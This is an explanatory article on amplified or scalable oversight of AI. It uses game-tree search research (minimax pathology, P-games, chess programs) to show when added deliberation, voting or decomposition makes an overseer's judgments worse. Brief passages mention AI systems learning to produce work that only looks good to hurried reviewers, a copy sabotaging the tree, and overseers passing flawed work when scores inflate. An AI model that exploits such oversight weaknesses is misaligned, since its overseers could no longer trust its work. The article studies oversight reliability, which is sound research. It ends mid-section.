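# When deeper deliberation makes an amplified overseer's judgments worse

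## What an amplified overseer is, and what it means for deliberation to backfire

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person, an AI model, or a combination of both that judges an AI system's work. Its judgments are used to approve or reject the work, or to train the system that produced it. Amplification makes an overseer more capable by letting it consult AI assistants or many copies of itself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for the challenge of supervising AI systems in this way even as those systems come to outperform human experts. Many other researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean much the same thing.

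Most proposals for amplifying an overseer add deliberation. The overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, looks further ahead, collects votes, or thinks longer before answering. This usually helps, but in some cases more deliberation produces a worse judgment. The oldest of these cases come from research on game-playing programs around 1980.

The demand for stronger overseers comes from the volume of AI work as much as from its difficulty. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume of output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action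 when agents carry out long chains of them. Hurried reviewers' mistakes can also feed back into training and teach the system to produce work that only looks good, as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

Suppose an AI system has written a 400-page engineering report on two designs for a flood barrier, and a reviewer has one afternoon to say which design the evidence supports. She can't read it all or redo the calculations, but she can tell that she needs to know whether the load calculations for each design are sound and whether the materials tests are. If she could give each question to a copy of herself who also had an afternoon, she would only have to combine the answers. A copy whose question was still too large could split it again.

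*Factored Cognition*, a project of the research nonprofit Ought, starts from a thought experiment like this. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers at once. Each copy may in turn delegate to 100 copies of its own. Two rounds of delegation can produce 10,000 copies at the bottom level, and three rounds can produce a million, though no copy works for more than 15 minutes or needs to see the whole problem.

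Two schemes turn the idea into a way of training AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a human expert answers a question by putting sub-questions to several copies of a model, and the model then learns from the combined answers. Each cycle gives the expert better assistants, so the model should gradually come to answer as a very large team of copies of the expert would. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models take turns arguing over a question while a human judge decides which of them gave the more true and useful information. The judge follows only one of an enormous number of possible lines of argument, and the hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

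Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, but they do point to informal use. They quote an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" and who sees no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another copy has written.

### A small tree

The reviewer's problem forms a tree. The root is the question of which design the evidence favours. Under it are two nodes, design A and design B, and under each design are two more, its load calculations and its materials tests. These last four are the leaves, because nobody splits them further. The tree has a depth of 2, because two levels lie below the root, and a branching factor (b) of 2, because each node above the leaves has two nodes under it. A regular tree of depth d has b^d leaves, so the number of leaves grows very quickly with depth.

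A search needs an evaluation function to score a node without looking at what lies below it. In a chess program, this may be a formula that counts pieces. Here it is the reviewer's impression after skimming a chapter. She gives design A 6 points out of 10 and design B 5, so she picks A.

Now she goes one level deeper. A barrier fails at its weakest point, so she gives each design the lower of its two scores. Her copies give A's calculations a 7 and its tests a 3, and they give B's calculations a 5 and its tests a 6. A therefore gets a 3 and B gets a 5. These are called backed-up values because she computed them from the nodes below instead of estimating them directly. At the root she takes the higher value and switches to B. Game programs use the same procedure, called minimax. They take the maximum on their own turns and the minimum on their opponent's, since the opponent will choose the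 reply that is worst for them.

Whether the extra level helped depends on whether that 3 is correct. If the tests really are bad, the skim missed a serious flaw and a copy caught it. But if the tests deserve a 6 and the copy misread a table, then A was the better design, by 6 to 5, and the skim had chosen correctly. In that case, one wrong answer among four overturned a correct choice, because taking the minimum passes the lowest score upward even when that score is a mistake.

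### Three ways to deliberate more

Adding levels is only one way to spend more effort on a question. An overseer can also collect more candidate answers or votes on the same question, or extend a single line of thought. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods for language models into four families that fit this division fairly well. Tree search adds levels, and parallel sampling adds candidates. A single line of thought is extended by a long chain of thought, in which the model writes out extended reasoning before it answers, or by multi-turn correction, in which the model repeatedly revises an answer in response to feedback. People also combine these methods. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by using parallel sampling and long chains of thought together, so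 added deliberation can clearly improve answers.

The distinction matters because deeper trees and longer chains can go wrong in different places. A deeper tree needs more leaf judgments and more steps to combine them. In a longer chain, each step builds on the previous ones, so an early error can carry through to the end unless the model detects it and backtracks.

With more candidates, the result depends on how the overseer picks among them. It can take the most frequent answer, or score every answer and keep the highest, a method known as best-of-N. More samples raise the chance that at least one answer is right, but Xia and colleagues point out that the answer the system returns does not necessarily become more likely to be right. Real scoring functions are imperfect, and a larger pool also contains more wrong answers that score well. In the studies they review, the quality of the selected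 answer tends to level off as the samples increase, and in some it falls. A mathematician with a proof checker largely avoids this problem, since the checker will pick out a correct proof if the pool contains one. An overseer typically does not, because scoring the answers is the hard part of its job.

### A better estimate and a better choice

"Worse" can mean that the score at the root drifts further from the truth, or that the overseer picks the wrong option more often. Luštrek's *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* calls these position error and move error, and one can fall while the other rises. Suppose the two designs deserve scores of 6 and 5. An overseer who scores them 9 and 8 is off by 3 points each time but still picks the better design. If further thought changes the scores to 5.4 and 5.5, both are far more accurate, but the overseer now picks the worse design.

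Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, found a gap of this kind in a real game. They used the chess endgame of king and rook against king, for which a complete database lists how many moves White needs to force mate from each of 28,056 positions. This gave them a perfect evaluation function, to which they added random noise of a chosen size. They then had a program search using the noisy values, to depths of up to 32 plies (a ply is one player's move), and compared the backed-up values with the true ones.

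The values hardly gained from depth. Where the initial noise was moderate, with a standard deviation below three moves, the typical error fell slightly, stayed level or rose; with heavier noise it only rose. Yet at moderate noise White played better with deeper search, up to a point, after which the quality of play stayed roughly constant. (An evaluation function that was nearly perfect to begin with had almost nothing to gain.)

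Sadikov and colleagues attribute this to a bias introduced by searching. White wants the quickest mate and so always picks the lowest number, and the lowest of several noisy numbers is usually one that noise has pushed down. The backed-up values therefore underestimated the distance to mate. But the shift was roughly the same for all positions, and adding a constant to every option doesn't change their order. Once the researchers subtracted the bias, the remaining error dropped sharply as the search deepened.

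A uniform shift in scores doesn't hurt a chess program, because the program only has to rank its moves. But overseers often have to decide whether a single piece of work clears a bar, and a uniform shift can change that decision. If work needs a 5 to count as safe and deliberation inflates every score by 2 points, a system that deserves a 4 gets a 6 and passes. The chess experiment did not test this, but the arithmetic means that good play is weaker reassurance about an overseer than it looks.

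### Random, systematic and shared error

How much repetition helps depends on whether the judge's errors are random, varying from one attempt to the next, or systematic, recurring whenever the same question is asked. A judge who gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right might have a 70% chance on every question, independently each time, or might always get seven questions in ten right and always get the other three wrong. Asking each question once can't distinguish these two judges. The table shows what happens when the overseer asks each question several times and takes the majority answer. It also includes a third judge, who leans towards the wrong answer but doesn't always give it.

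| The judge's chance of being right on a question | One answer | Majority of 5 | Majority of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 100% on seven questions in ten, 0% on the other three | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% on every question | 40% | 32% | 17% |

The last row is about the simplest example of deliberation that backfires. Each additional vote is as good as the one before, but the verdict gets steadily worse because voting amplifies whichever way the judge already leans. Most real judges presumably face questions of all three sorts.

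The systematic part of a language model's error can be large. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and took its most common answer. The questions came from a mixed set of difficult tasks, including reading long documents and detecting deception. The most common answer was right 68.9% of the time, and there is little reason to expect that another 20 attempts per question would have changed many of the wrong ones.

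The obvious remedy is to ask different judges. It works to the extent that they make different mistakes, and fails to the extent of their shared error, the mistakes that several judges make together on the same question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven developers, on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

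k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges came to about 2.2 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could take the total past 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, against roughly 94% for independent judges with the same individual records, and the best single judge managed 71.8% alone. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. Still, the same pattern appeared on a different kind of task, in which the judges compared pairs of answers.

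Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human raters and those of a model, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini. The reviewer's errors overlap even more with those of her copies, because every copy in the tree shares her systematic errors. For example, if she does not know that a certain materials test is unreliable, none of her copies will know it either.

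### When deliberation backfires

Deliberation backfires when, over a whole class of questions, the answer at the root tends to get worse as the overseer adds levels, votes or steps. A single mistake, such as misreading a table, doesn't count. In games this is called lookahead pathology, and *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) showed that it affects an infinite class of game trees. The term applies only to searches that stop before the end of the game, because a search that reaches the end can use true results instead of estimates. An overseer can rarely avoid estimates this way, since the leaves of a question about an engineering report are themselves somebody's judgments.

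The central question is under what conditions more deliberation makes the answer at the root worse, assuming everyone doing the work is trying to get it right. Sabotage by one of the copies would be a different failure, and in some ways an easier one to explain. Debate only partly meets this assumption, because the judge is trying to get the answer right but one of the debaters may be defending a false one.

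There appears to be no published proof that the results about games apply directly to trees of questions. A game tree alternates between two opponents and combines values by a fixed rule, while an overseer's copies cooperate, and the person combining their answers can notice that one looks odd and ask again. The flood-barrier tree behaved like a game because its scoring rule was a minimum followed by a maximum, but many real questions combine their parts in other ways.

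## Board-splitting games: deeper search that chooses worse moves

In the late 1970s, people who wrote chess programs assumed that a deeper search gave a better move. Donald Beal tried to calculate how large the benefit was. Using a very simple model of a game tree, he found that a backed-up value was slightly less reliable than the evaluations beneath it, and that each further level of search made it even less reliable. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) republished this 1980 analysis along with the six explanations he had considered at the time. One was that choosing a move might differ from scoring a position.

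Dana Nau reached a similar conclusion in a 1979 doctoral thesis at Duke University and named the effect "pathology". The Chessprogramming Wiki treats the two discoveries as independent. Beal had asked whether deeper search makes the estimated value of a position more accurate, while Nau asked whether it helps the player pick the right move.

Nau's first proof covered game trees in which the player has m good moves and n bad ones wherever a choice matters, and it assumed that the evaluation function's errors are independent of each other. Nau proved that for almost every such evaluation function, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, the chance of a correct choice approaches m/(m + n) as the search deepens. This is the same as the chance of picking a good move at random. But nobody plays games with trees like these, so the next step was to find pathology in a game with actual rules.

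### The rules of the game

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, had already invented a suitable game to measure the efficiency of search procedures. Nau (1982) used it in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* to test whether deeper search helps.

In a small version, two players share a four-by-four board. Before play starts, each square independently receives a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, which leaves eight squares in two columns. The second player cuts the remaining squares in half horizontally and throws one half away, which leaves a two-by-two block. The first player then keeps one column, and the second player keeps one of the two squares in that column. If the last square holds a 1, the second player wins; otherwise, the first player wins. Bigger boards make longer games, and cutting the board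 into b strips instead of two gives a branching factor of b. Nau later called these P-games, after Pearl.

The obvious evaluation function counts the 1s, since the more 1s a board has, the more likely it is that the player with the last move can force a win. But the count ignores how the 1s are arranged, so two boards with the same count can have different winners. Suppose four squares are left, two of them are 1s, and the first player is about to choose a column. If both 1s are in the same column, the first player keeps the other column and wins. If they are in different columns, the second player can choose a 1 and win whichever column the first player keeps.

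The proportion of 1s has to be just right, or one side nearly always wins on a large board. Let k be the probability that a position is lost for the player about to move, assuming that both sides play perfectly from then on. With two moves available, a position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The squares are independent, so the two positions are independent too, and each is won for the opponent with probability 1 − k. For k to be the same at every level, it must satisfy

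k = (1 − k)²

which gives k = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Nau therefore gave each square a 0.382 chance of holding a 1.

### How mistakes pass up the tree

Suppose the evaluation function returns only "won" or "lost" and is wrong about 10% of won leaves and 10% of lost leaves, with independent errors. A search can then score a lost position higher up the tree as won (a false win), or a won position as lost (a false loss). Let x be the rate of false wins among lost positions at one level, and y the rate of false losses among won positions at the same level.

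Consider a lost position one level up. Both of its moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, and the search has to read both of them correctly. If it misreads either one, it will think it has found a winning move. The new rate of false wins is therefore

1 − (1 − y)²

With y at 10%, this is 19%.

A won position is harder to get wrong. In about 76% of won positions exactly one of the two moves wins, and in the other 24% both do. When only one move wins, the search misses the win if it misreads the position after that move and also reads the other position correctly. (If it misreads both, the second mistake hides the first, and the search calls the position won for the wrong reason.) When both moves win, the search has to misread both. The new rate of false losses is

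0.764 × x × (1 − y) + 0.236 × x²

which comes to 7.1%. Since 38.2% of positions are lost and 61.8% are won, the overall error rate is 0.382 × 19.0% + 0.618 × 7.1%, or 11.7%. These formulas are the two-move case of equations that Luštrek gives for any branching factor. Applying them repeatedly produces the following table.

| Levels backed up | False wins, among lost positions | False losses, among won positions | All positions scored wrongly |
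|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% |

Four more levels bring the overall error to about 32%. A false loss at one level causes a false win at the next, and vice versa, so adding a single level can make one kind of mistake rarer and the other much more common. Whether the search stopped at an odd or an even level would therefore matter a good deal to someone who minds false approvals more than false rejections.

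Worse values lead to worse choices in this model, though they did not in the rook endgame of Sadikov and colleagues. If a player has one winning move and one losing move, and tosses a coin when the search scores them the same, the chance of choosing wrongly is the average of the two error rates, (x + y)/2. When the player evaluates the two resulting positions directly, the choice is wrong 10% of the time. Backing up their values from one, two, three and four levels further down raises this to 13%, 14%, 18% and 19%, respectively.

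### Why the errors grow

In Beal's calculation, small errors grow at each level by a factor of 1.24 when the branching factor is 2, 1.62 when it is 5 and 1.97 when it is 10. He got these figures by adding up cases, but a simple count gives the same ones.

Imagine flipping the value of one child, from won to lost or the reverse, while leaving its sibling alone. In a binary tree, this changes the parent's value only if the sibling is won for the opponent. If the sibling is lost for the opponent, the player can move there and win, so the value of the flipped child makes no difference. The sibling is won for the opponent with probability 0.618, which means that each child has a 0.618 chance of mattering. The expected number of children that matter is 2 × 0.618, or 1.236. With b children it is

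b × (1 − k)^(b − 1)

where k is now the solution of k = (1 − k)^b. Mathematicians who study Boolean functions, which turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output, call this expected number the total influence of the function.

If each child has a small, independent chance of being wrong, the parent's chance of being wrong is about that chance multiplied by the total influence. An error rate of 1% grows to 1.23% in one step. An error rate of 10% grows to 11.7%, not the 12.4% that multiplication gives, because two mistakes under the same parent sometimes cancel out.

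Beal's analysis covers only minimax, but the same count works for any rule that combines yes-or-no answers. Suppose an overseer asks three unrelated questions, each equally likely to have a true answer of yes or no, and goes with the majority. Each answer affects the verdict only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so the total influence of the three answers is 1.5. A 10% error rate in the answers then becomes a 13.6% error rate in the verdict. The same majority rule reduces error when the answers are redundant. If three copies answer the same question, the true answer is the same for all three, so flipping one can't change the majority, and a 10% error rate falls to 2.8% if the copies err independently.

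### Ties that leave nothing to choose between

An evaluation function with more than two values can also fail by giving every move the same score. Nau (1983) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* that, under certain conditions, this becomes almost certain as the search deepens.

The theorem applies to trees in which every position within reach of the search has exactly b moves. Let h be the highest score the evaluation function can return, and let c be the lowest probability of receiving h among the positions in the tree. Scores may depend on each other, provided that a position's probability of receiving h, given the scores of the other positions at its level, is never less than its unconditional probability divided by a fixed number p, the dependence bound. The threshold w(b) is the value of k for a tree with b moves per position. It is 0.382 for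 b = 2, 0.245 for b = 5 and 0.056 for b = 50, and it approaches zero as b grows. Nau proved that if c/p is greater than w(b), the probability that all the moves at the root receive the same backed-up value approaches 1 as the depth grows. When they do, the player has to choose at random.

For example, suppose b = 5 and each leaf has an independent 30% chance of the top score. The player who wants high scores picks the best of five leaves, so a position one level up has the top score with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The opponent wants low scores and can avoid the top score unless all five options have it, which happens with probability 0.83⁵, or 40%. The next two levels give 92% and 66%, and the two after that give 99.6% and 98%. At a depth of 6, then, there is at least a 98% chance that the five moves at the root are tied. If each leaf instead had a 20% chance of the top score, which is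 below the threshold of 0.245, the first two figures would be 67% and 14%, and the probability would fall toward zero as depth increased.

Since w(b) falls as b rises, any fixed value of c/p above zero will exceed w(b) once the branching factor is large enough. A fine-grained evaluation function, which can return many distinct values, may escape the theorem because it gives the top score too rarely, but it may still perform badly. P-games turned out to be pathological even though they do not meet all the theorem's conditions. Nau pointed out that c is zero in these games, because a position that is lost for certain can never receive the highest possible count.

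### What Nau measured

Nau generated random boards and kept those on which the player to move had at least one winning move and one losing move. He took one move of each kind and checked which one a minimax search ranked higher. A tie counted as half a correct choice, so guessing would score 0.5. He ran 3,200 games for every combination of board size and branching factor.

He repeated the experiment on what he called N-games, which have the same boards, moves and evaluation function as P-games but fill in the squares differently. Each move in the game tree independently receives a value of +1 or −1. A final square's total is the sum of the values of the moves leading to it, and the square counts as a win for the last player if that total is positive. Two squares whose paths divide only at the last move share every earlier value, so their totals differ by at most 2. Neighbouring positions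 in N-games therefore tend to have similar true values, a property called local similarity, whereas the values of siblings in a P-game are independent.

The table gives the share of correct choices with six moves left to play.

| Search depth | P-games, b = 2 | P-games, b = 5 | N-games, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.809 | 0.637 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 0.806 | 0.612 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 0.602 | 0.996 |
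| 4 | 0.833 | 0.577 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With five moves per position, deeper search made the choices steadily worse in P-games and steadily better in N-games. Some of the changes from one depth to the next could be due to chance, since a figure near 0.6 from 3,200 games has a standard error of up to about 0.009. The total fall from 0.637 to 0.577 is much too large to be due to chance. At a depth of 5, the search gets within one move of the end, where the count is enough to tell won positions from lost ones, so all the choices become correct.

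Binary P-games show the same decline if they are long enough. Nau's exact calculations put the chance of a correct choice with 13 moves left at 61.6% for a search of depth 1, 57.0% at depth 9 and 52.1% at depth 11. At depth 12 it jumps to 100%. The decline is not perfectly steady, since the figure recovers to 59.2% at depth 10, but a player who looks only one move ahead still chooses better than one who searches to any depth from 2 to 11. (Nau calculated games of up to 15 moves. He tried 16, but the computer crashed after about 48 hours of processor time.)

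The comparison between P-games and N-games does not fully isolate the effect of similarity between siblings, because counting squares also works far better in N-games to begin with. But Beal's growth factor applies to small errors too, so low initial error would not by itself make the choices improve with depth. Similarity could explain the improvement, because when siblings are alike, a won position usually has several winning moves, and the search misses the win only if it misjudges all of them.

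Beal found much the same in a later version of his own model, in which all the positions in some sibling groups had the same value. With 16 moves per position, deeper search began to reduce errors once such groups made up more than about 30% of the total. The similarity of sibling positions became one of the main explanations for why chess programs don't show pathology.

### How quickly the evaluation would have to improve

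The calculation above assumed a 10% error at the leaves whatever the depth. A defender of deep search could object that the error should shrink with depth, because a deeper search evaluates positions closer to the end of the game, which are easier to judge.

P-games already have this advantage. A player who simply compares the counts after each move chooses correctly 58.8% of the time with 15 moves left and 94.7% of the time with three left. Pathology occurs despite this improvement. According to Nau, Pearl worked out in a 1983 paper that, for a certain class of games and a wide class of evaluation functions, avoiding pathology requires the error to shrink by more than 50% with each additional level of search.

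That is a demanding requirement. In the P-games just mentioned, the share of wrong choices fell from 41.2% to 5.3% over 12 levels, an average of about 16% per level, though the comparison is rough because wrong choices and wrong evaluations are different quantities. Pearl's figure is also stricter than Beal's growth factor would suggest, since a 19% reduction per level is enough to offset growth by a factor of 1.236. The difference may arise because errors grow unevenly. In the first table, a single level nearly doubled the rate of false wins, from 10% to 19%, and preventing that would have required halving the error at the leaves.

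Hermann Kaindl, who thought that theorists had made too much of pathology, objected in *Minimaxing* that Pearl had derived the requirement for positions whose values are independent. He suggested repeating the analysis for dependent values. The 50% figure therefore applies to trees like those of P-games, not to search in general.

An evaluation function can also improve by scoring some positions exactly. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a paper first presented in 1985, tested this on Pearl's game. Some boards are obviously decided. If a column contains only 0s, for example, the player who chooses columns can keep it and win. Abramson wrote an evaluation function that recognised such patterns, gave those boards an extreme score, and counted the 1s on all others. He then matched a player who saw only the next move against one who looked further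 ahead, on 100 random boards at each setting. Wherever deeper search was harmful with the plain count, it was not harmful with the improved function. The samples were small, and a function that recognises only some forced wins could still fail on other boards. But the siblings were just as independent under the improved function, so independence alone doesn't make deeper search harmful.

### Combining the same estimates differently

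Pearl (1981), in *Heuristic Search Theory*, blamed minimax itself, because it treats uncertain estimates as if they were the true values. People had defended deep search by comparing it to filtering out noise, because a deeper search looks at more positions and more samples should mean less error. Pearl replied that this holds only if the samples are combined according to the rules of statistics.

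Suppose the numbers at the leaves are probabilities that the player has a forced win. After move A, the opponent can choose between positions with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and after move B, between 0.2 and 0.9. Minimax assumes the opponent will take the lower number, so it values A at 0.3 and B at 0.2, and picks A. But the player has a forced win after a move only if both of the opponent's replies leave a winning position. If the probabilities are independent, the chance of this is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B, so B is the better move. Pearl's alternative, the product rule, multiplies the probabilities of winning at the opponent's turns. At the player's turns, it multiplies the probabilities of not winning and subtracts the result from 1.

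Pearl also defended minimax. A real opponent can't see forced wins either, and one who shares the player's estimates will choose the reply with the lower number. Against such an opponent, the minimax values of 0.3 and 0.2 are correct.

Nau tried the product rule on binary P-games, and the pathology disappeared. Choices improved with depth at every game length he tested, with exceptions small enough to be noise. With ten moves left and a search of depth 8, the product rule chose correctly 74.7% of the time and minimax 58.1%, although both used the same evaluations of the same positions. In N-games the two rules were almost equally good, with minimax perhaps slightly ahead.

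Nau then had the product rule play against minimax. He generated 1,600 boards for games of ten moves and used each board twice, so that each side went first once. The product rule won only marginally more games. Its best result with the simple count was 54.0%, and at a depth of 3 it lost more games than it won. Nau called this "somewhat disappointing" and explained that one good decision is worth little if the player makes a bad one two moves later, and that for much of the game the product rule was only slightly better at choosing moves. At a depth of 6, it chose correctly 68.4% of the time with ten moves left, against 65.0% for minimax, and once seven moves remained both sides played perfectly. Nau used the possible sequences of good and bad decisions to predict that the product rule would win 53.9% of games at that depth, and it won 54.0%.

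The margin is also small because the starting position decided the winner on most boards, whichever rule each side used. *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (Nau, Purdom and Tzeng, 2013; first presented in 1985) therefore counted only the boards on which one rule won from both sides. The product rule won 43.8% of these at a depth of 3, 61.4% at a depth of 6 and 68.8% at a depth of 8. A compromise rule, halfway between the product rule and minimax, beat minimax on 77.4% of such boards at a depth of 8. The researchers had expected something of the kind, because real play lies somewhere between the assumptions behind the two rules. Minimax is right if the player's opinion of each position will never change, and the product rule is right if the player will make no mistakes after the current move.

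Programs that use minimax save a great deal of work by skipping branches that can't affect the result. Programs that use the product rule can't do this, because every position affects the result at least a little. The rule also doesn't suit every game. Chi and Nau (2013), in *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, compared it with minimax on a small version of kalah, a board game in which players move and capture stones. The product rule did better at depths 2, 4, 6 and 7, and minimax did better at depth 3. When they changed the rules so that play continued after one side had run out of moves, minimax did better at every depth from 2 to 7.

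Chi and Nau had a measure that predicted this: how often the lower-scored of two positions is won when the higher-scored one is in fact lost. The figure was 26% in ordinary kalah, 23% in the version that favoured minimax, and 30% in a third version, where the product rule won at every depth. Three versions of one small game are weak evidence, but the reasoning behind the measure is sound. Taking the maximum loses little if a lower-scored move is almost never better than a higher-scored one. But if the moves are independent, a lower-scored move may well win when the highest-scored one loses, and minimax ignores that possibility.

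## Chess programs: why depth usually helps, and the horizon effect

Unlike Nau's board-splitting programs, chess programs play better when a faster computer lets them look further ahead. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, report that in popular games such as chess and checkers, deeper search has almost always produced a stronger player.

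Depth helps in chess even when the evaluations carry no information about who is ahead. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal and Martin Smith showed in 1994 that a program with random leaf scores plays better when it searches deeper. The likely reason is that the highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Backing up the scores therefore favours positions where the player has many moves and the opponent has few, and freedom to move is an advantage in chess.

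Beal's original model and P-games must leave out something that chess has. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about what it is.

### Siblings that resemble each other

Nau's own candidate was the similarity of sibling positions, which N-games have and P-games lack. Most chess moves change little, so the positions they lead to should have similar values. Luštrek checked this in a 2007 doctoral thesis, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, using Crafty, a strong open-source chess program. Luštrek sampled positions that Crafty visited during a game and compared its score for each with its score for the position one move earlier. The differences formed roughly a bell curve, with most close to zero. Nobody knows the true values of most chess positions, so the test had to rely on Crafty's scores, and some of the similarity may come from the evaluation function rather than from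 chess.

Zuckerman and colleagues note that later work by Nau and others treated two other proposals as special cases of local similarity. Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams argued in 1982 that minimax reduces error if enough of the positions at each level are easy to evaluate reliably. Nau found that a pathological game can stop being pathological if players can reach the same position by more than one route. Extra routes make siblings more alike, because siblings that lead to some of the same positions tend to have similar values.

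### Games that end early

Pearl pointed instead to the early endings in chess, which he called traps. A chess game can end suddenly after a blunder, whereas a board-splitting game always lasts the same number of moves. A search that reaches a trap can use the actual result instead of an estimate, and a deeper search finds more traps. These results could make the average leaf accurate enough to offset the errors that minimax adds, even if the evaluation function improves only slowly from level to level.

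Abramson's repair of the board-splitting game supports Pearl, with one amendment. Board-splitting games never end early, yet pathology disappeared once the evaluation function identified some forced wins in the middle of the game. It matters that some values are exact, but not whether play stops there. The improved function also helped on boards small enough that the plain count did no harm. A player who could see 10 levels into a 12-level game won 66 of 100 games with the plain count and 90 with the improved function, though part of that gap arose because the patterns Abramson chose favoured this player.

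Early endings probably explain only part of why deeper search helps in chess. In a quiet middlegame, few of the lines a program can search end in checkmate, but many lose a queen, and an evaluation function that counts pieces will rarely misjudge those.

### Errors that are near misses

That last point suggests a problem with Beal's model, which gives every position the same chance of being misread. A player who is a queen down therefore looks like a winner as often as a player in a balanced position. Real evaluation functions make most of their errors in close positions.

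Luštrek, Bratko and Gams built a model with this property. They gave each leaf a true value between 0 and 1, independently of its siblings, and computed the values of the positions above by minimax. The evaluation function returned the true value plus random noise, whose typical size was the same at every depth. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) describes the model as otherwise equivalent to Beal's. Luštrek, Bratko and Gams's model is not pathological, even though its siblings are independent and it has no early endings.

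To see why, suppose each position has two moves and counts as won for the maximising player if its true value is above 0.382, the k of the previous section. An evaluation that is never off by more than 0.1 can confuse a win with a loss only if the true value is within 0.1 of 0.382. The table shows how many positions are that close, assuming the leaf values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Levels above the leaves | Positions within 0.1 of the boundary |
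|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 8 | 82% |
| 10 | 95% |

Near the top of the tree, almost every position is close to the boundary between won and lost, because the maximum steps have removed low values and the minimum steps have removed high ones. Near the bottom, most positions are clearly won or lost. A deeper search therefore evaluates positions that are harder to misjudge, even though the evaluation function is no more precise there.

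For very small errors, the benefit and harm of deeper search cancel, because the share of positions at risk falls by a factor of 1.236 with each extra level of depth, which is exactly Beal's growth factor for two moves. Luštrek compared the two effects for larger errors, using an approximation that works best when errors are modest, and found that the benefit was always larger. In simulations with very heavy noise, however, the pathology returned.

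Earlier researchers had tried more than two values and seen no improvement. According to Luštrek, Bratko and Gams gave the extra values no meaning in their 1982 model, while Pearl let the evaluation return more values but kept only two true values. Neither change made large mistakes rarer than small ones, which seems to be what matters.

Sadikov and colleagues defended the use of a scale of true values against the objection that every chess position is really just won, drawn or lost. They argued that a player who knew only which positions were won could move from one won position to another forever and would deliver checkmate only by accident. To make progress, the player also needs to know which wins are closer.

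### How taking a maximum can reduce error

The real-valued model explains why deep leaves are easier to judge. Luštrek also asked what happens to an error when a program takes the maximum of two noisy scores.

Suppose a position has two moves with true scores of 6 and 5. The position's true score is 6, since the player can choose the better move. The evaluation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score.

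Suppose the better move scores too low, such as 4.8. The worse move scores 5 on average, so it will often score more than 4.8 and bring the maximum back towards 6. If the better move scores too high, such as 7, the worse move usually has no effect. The worse move can cause an error by scoring above 6 itself, but this happens only about 16% of the time. It is therefore more likely to correct an error than to cause one. The same applies to the minimum when the opponent is to move.

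In this example the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.87 in one step. The maximum is also too high by 0.2 on average, but a uniform bias doesn't affect the ranking. If a player compares two moves whose true values differ by 1, the chance of choosing the wrong one is 24% when the scores come directly from the evaluation function and about 21% when they come from one level further down. Luštrek calculated the effect for up to ten levels and found that the error kept falling, though more and more slowly.

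The bias can build up if one player has many more moves than the other, because taking the maximum over many moves raises the score more than taking the minimum over a few moves lowers it. Luštrek attributes the drift of backed-up values away from the truth in the rook endgame studied by Sadikov and colleagues to this imbalance, and notes that the drift did not appear in endgames where the two sides had about the same number of moves.

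How much taking the maximum helps depends on the size of the noise relative to the gap between the moves. If the noise is very small, the worse move almost never scores high enough to correct a score that is too low. If the noise is very large, the choice is close to a guess at any depth. Having more moves increased the benefit in this model, because each additional inferior move was another chance to make such a correction. A high branching factor is therefore not harmful in itself.

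### When few values and many moves undo the benefit

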